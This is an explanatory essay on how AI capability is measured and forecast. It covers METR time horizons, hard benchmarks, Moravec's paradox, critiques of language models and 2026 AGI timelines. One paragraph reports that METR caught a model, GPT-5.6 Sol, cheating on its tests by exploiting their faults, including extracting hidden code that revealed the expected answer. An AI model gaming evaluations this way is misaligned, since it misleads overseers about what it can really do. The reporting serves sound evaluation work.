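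The researchers pay skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and average the successful times. An AI agent, a model with tools for acting on a computer, then tries each task several times. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. For example, an agent might complete 90% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon on the same curve is about 32 minutes.

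| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts GPT-5's horizon at around three hours and suggests that its tasks are 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2's. This is reasonable if difficulty means the time a task takes a person. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task must be a single piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

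The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates by other groups were closer to four months. Horizons would have to double about 5.6 times to go from a week's work to a year's work, which would take 17 months at 89 days per doubling but over three years at seven months.

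METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, mainly because it had few tasks that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The choice of tasks also affects the result. GPT-5's horizon was about 2.3 hours on the original set and 3.6 hours on the enlarged one. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction of 60% or none at all.

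Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

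Mistakes of this size shift a forecast only slightly. If the true horizons are all 30% lower than the measured ones, the trend reaches any given length about half a doubling time later, which is two months if the doubling time is four months. The forecast could be much further off if success on these tasks didn't carry over to other kinds of work.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, based on the new tasks, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

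### Tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, while ordinary work depends on context and often has no agreed answer. Companies have begun to publish how their own agents do on such work. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

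A 50% horizon of about three hours is far below a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam considers this proof that the benchmarks are misleading. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

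Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on the times of testers who are skilled but new to each problem. Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer a week could therefore take OpenAI's researchers half a day, which is close to the task length at which their agents succeed about half the time. The gap at 80% success is too large for this to explain. Agents seem to be less dependable at real work than a curve fitted to clean tasks implies, and Naam finds that this gap grew between June and October.

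METR has tried to measure judgement directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two tests, but they suggest the same weakness as OpenAI's records.

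### Benchmarks built to be hard

Experts have also tried to write tests that would stay difficult. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is at research level. When Epoch introduced the first problems in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of small games that people can all solve but that were designed to be too hard for machines. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

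| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Best score at launch | about 5% | 0.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |

Epoch's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction in June, after reviewers found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores in the table are not strictly comparable. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 42 of the 43. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the model then solved the remaining one. OpenAI, which built Astra, had also funded FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, but no plausible advantage from this would raise a score from 5% to nearly 100%.

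In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports two scores from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The lower score is still over a hundred times the best score when ARC-AGI-3 launched, less than six months earlier.

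The designers judged reasonably well what the models of the time could do, but very poorly how long the benchmarks would stay difficult. Radó and Brady made the same kind of error about the busy beaver. However, a benchmark must have answers that somebody can score, and developers can train on similar problems. Abilities that nobody knows how to test may have improved much less, and there would be no low scores to show it.

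### Moravec's paradox

In July 1966 Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a summer project in which the laboratory's student workers would write a large part of a visual system. The system would divide a camera picture into likely objects and background, and eventually name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Programs that could reliably name the contents of ordinary photographs didn't appear until the 2010s.

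Computers had long been doing algebra and beating most people at chess when Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to make them perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to evolution. Seeing and moving have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years, so they work extremely well and need no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are bad at it.

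If he is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that does it, and may even put tasks in the wrong order. Systems of late 2026 partly fit this pattern. They do mathematics that few people can do, but in a January note, METR (2026) reported that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Newer models may do better.

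Other results don't fit the claim that older abilities are harder to reproduce. Object recognition is among the brain's oldest abilities, yet machines became good at it once they could learn from labelled photographs. Vision was hard to program by hand, but that is different from being hard to learn. Judging a philosophical argument is recent in evolutionary terms and feels difficult, and language models are still worse at it than people.

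The OpenAI figures are also uneven in a way that evolution doesn't explain. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and 29% of those that involved building environments to train or test them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the successor released in November solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. A person would usually find the second task easier.

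The supply of examples and the ability to check answers explain more of these cases than evolutionary age does. Labeled photographs and theorems with proofs provide plenty of both, whereas a robot in a kitchen gets few examples, and a researcher choosing a direction may wait years to learn whether the choice was right. Someone without a theory of cognition could use this rule to estimate which tasks will be hard for machines, but not to work out how many examples would be enough.

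### Doubts about the route

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s on that early successes in AI need not be first steps towards human intelligence. His brother Stuart compared calling them first steps to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can climb no further than the top of the tree. We can't tell from a rising score alone whether a method has such a limit.

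Dreyfus thought that programs made of explicit rules would never capture how people see what is relevant in an everyday situation. He was largely right about those programs, and language models got much further by abandoning explicit rules. His logical point still applies to them. Progress from two-second tasks to week-long ones is much better evidence of a continuing path than success at one game would be, but the tasks are ones whose results can be checked, and the path to good judgement may be different.

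Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). One of his arguments is that a model writes one token at a time, so its errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a thousand-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a ten-thousand-token answer is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

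The arithmetic holds only if the model can't recover from an error. Models now check their work and test the programs they write. Horizons could hardly have grown from minutes to days if models didn't correct their errors. The argument is stronger for tasks that give the model no feedback on its errors, and OpenAI and METR also find the models weak at these tasks.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 10^14 bytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, but of a different kind, and the child also learns by handling objects. This may explain why progress on physical tasks such as making coffee was slow, but it doesn't show which knowledge text lacks. In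 a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it, but models answered such questions correctly within about a year.

Van Rooij and colleagues raise a different objection. They call AI systems decoys, arguing that matching people's test results isn't the same as reproducing their cognition. If reproducing cognition means reproducing the brain's mechanism, they are correct, but AGI doesn't require reproducing that mechanism. If it means reproducing behaviour, the force of the objection depends on how much behaviour the tests cover. METR found that its agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic score. The high scores therefore overstate how closely the models match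 people, but this doesn't mean the match is an illusion.

### Forecasts in 2026

Current forecasts of AGI differ by more than twenty years at the median, and they don't all forecast the same thing.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | mid-2028 |
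| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, July 2026 | a "general AI system", which among other things can assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Experts in the same survey | the same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

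Kokotajlo's date comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which he wrote with Lifland and Halstead. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's figures, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, as judged by most of the panel, was 80%. Someone who gave that probability and a conditional median of 2050 would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050.

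The milestones explain part of the difference. An AI that replaces programmers might still be worse than a good judge or head teacher, and the institute's definition covers every occupation. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Suppose the horizon in the hardest occupation is a thousandth of the horizon in software. Closing that gap would take ten doublings, or a little over three years at four months each and nearly six at seven months. Even the slower rate would only move a date of 2028 to about 2034, so most of the difference between 2028 and 2050 must have another cause. People who expect AGI around 2050 presumably doubt that the trend will last or that it applies to every occupation.

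Forecasters also disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far. Its main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty.

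Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR. The scores cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

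Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions by comparing 2026 with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges from the METR report that events are several months ahead of the scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Naam finds that the real tasks agents can do are less than a hundredth as long as those in the scenario. Both could be right, because they measure different things. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and an assistant can speed up a research team even if it cannot do a day's work alone.
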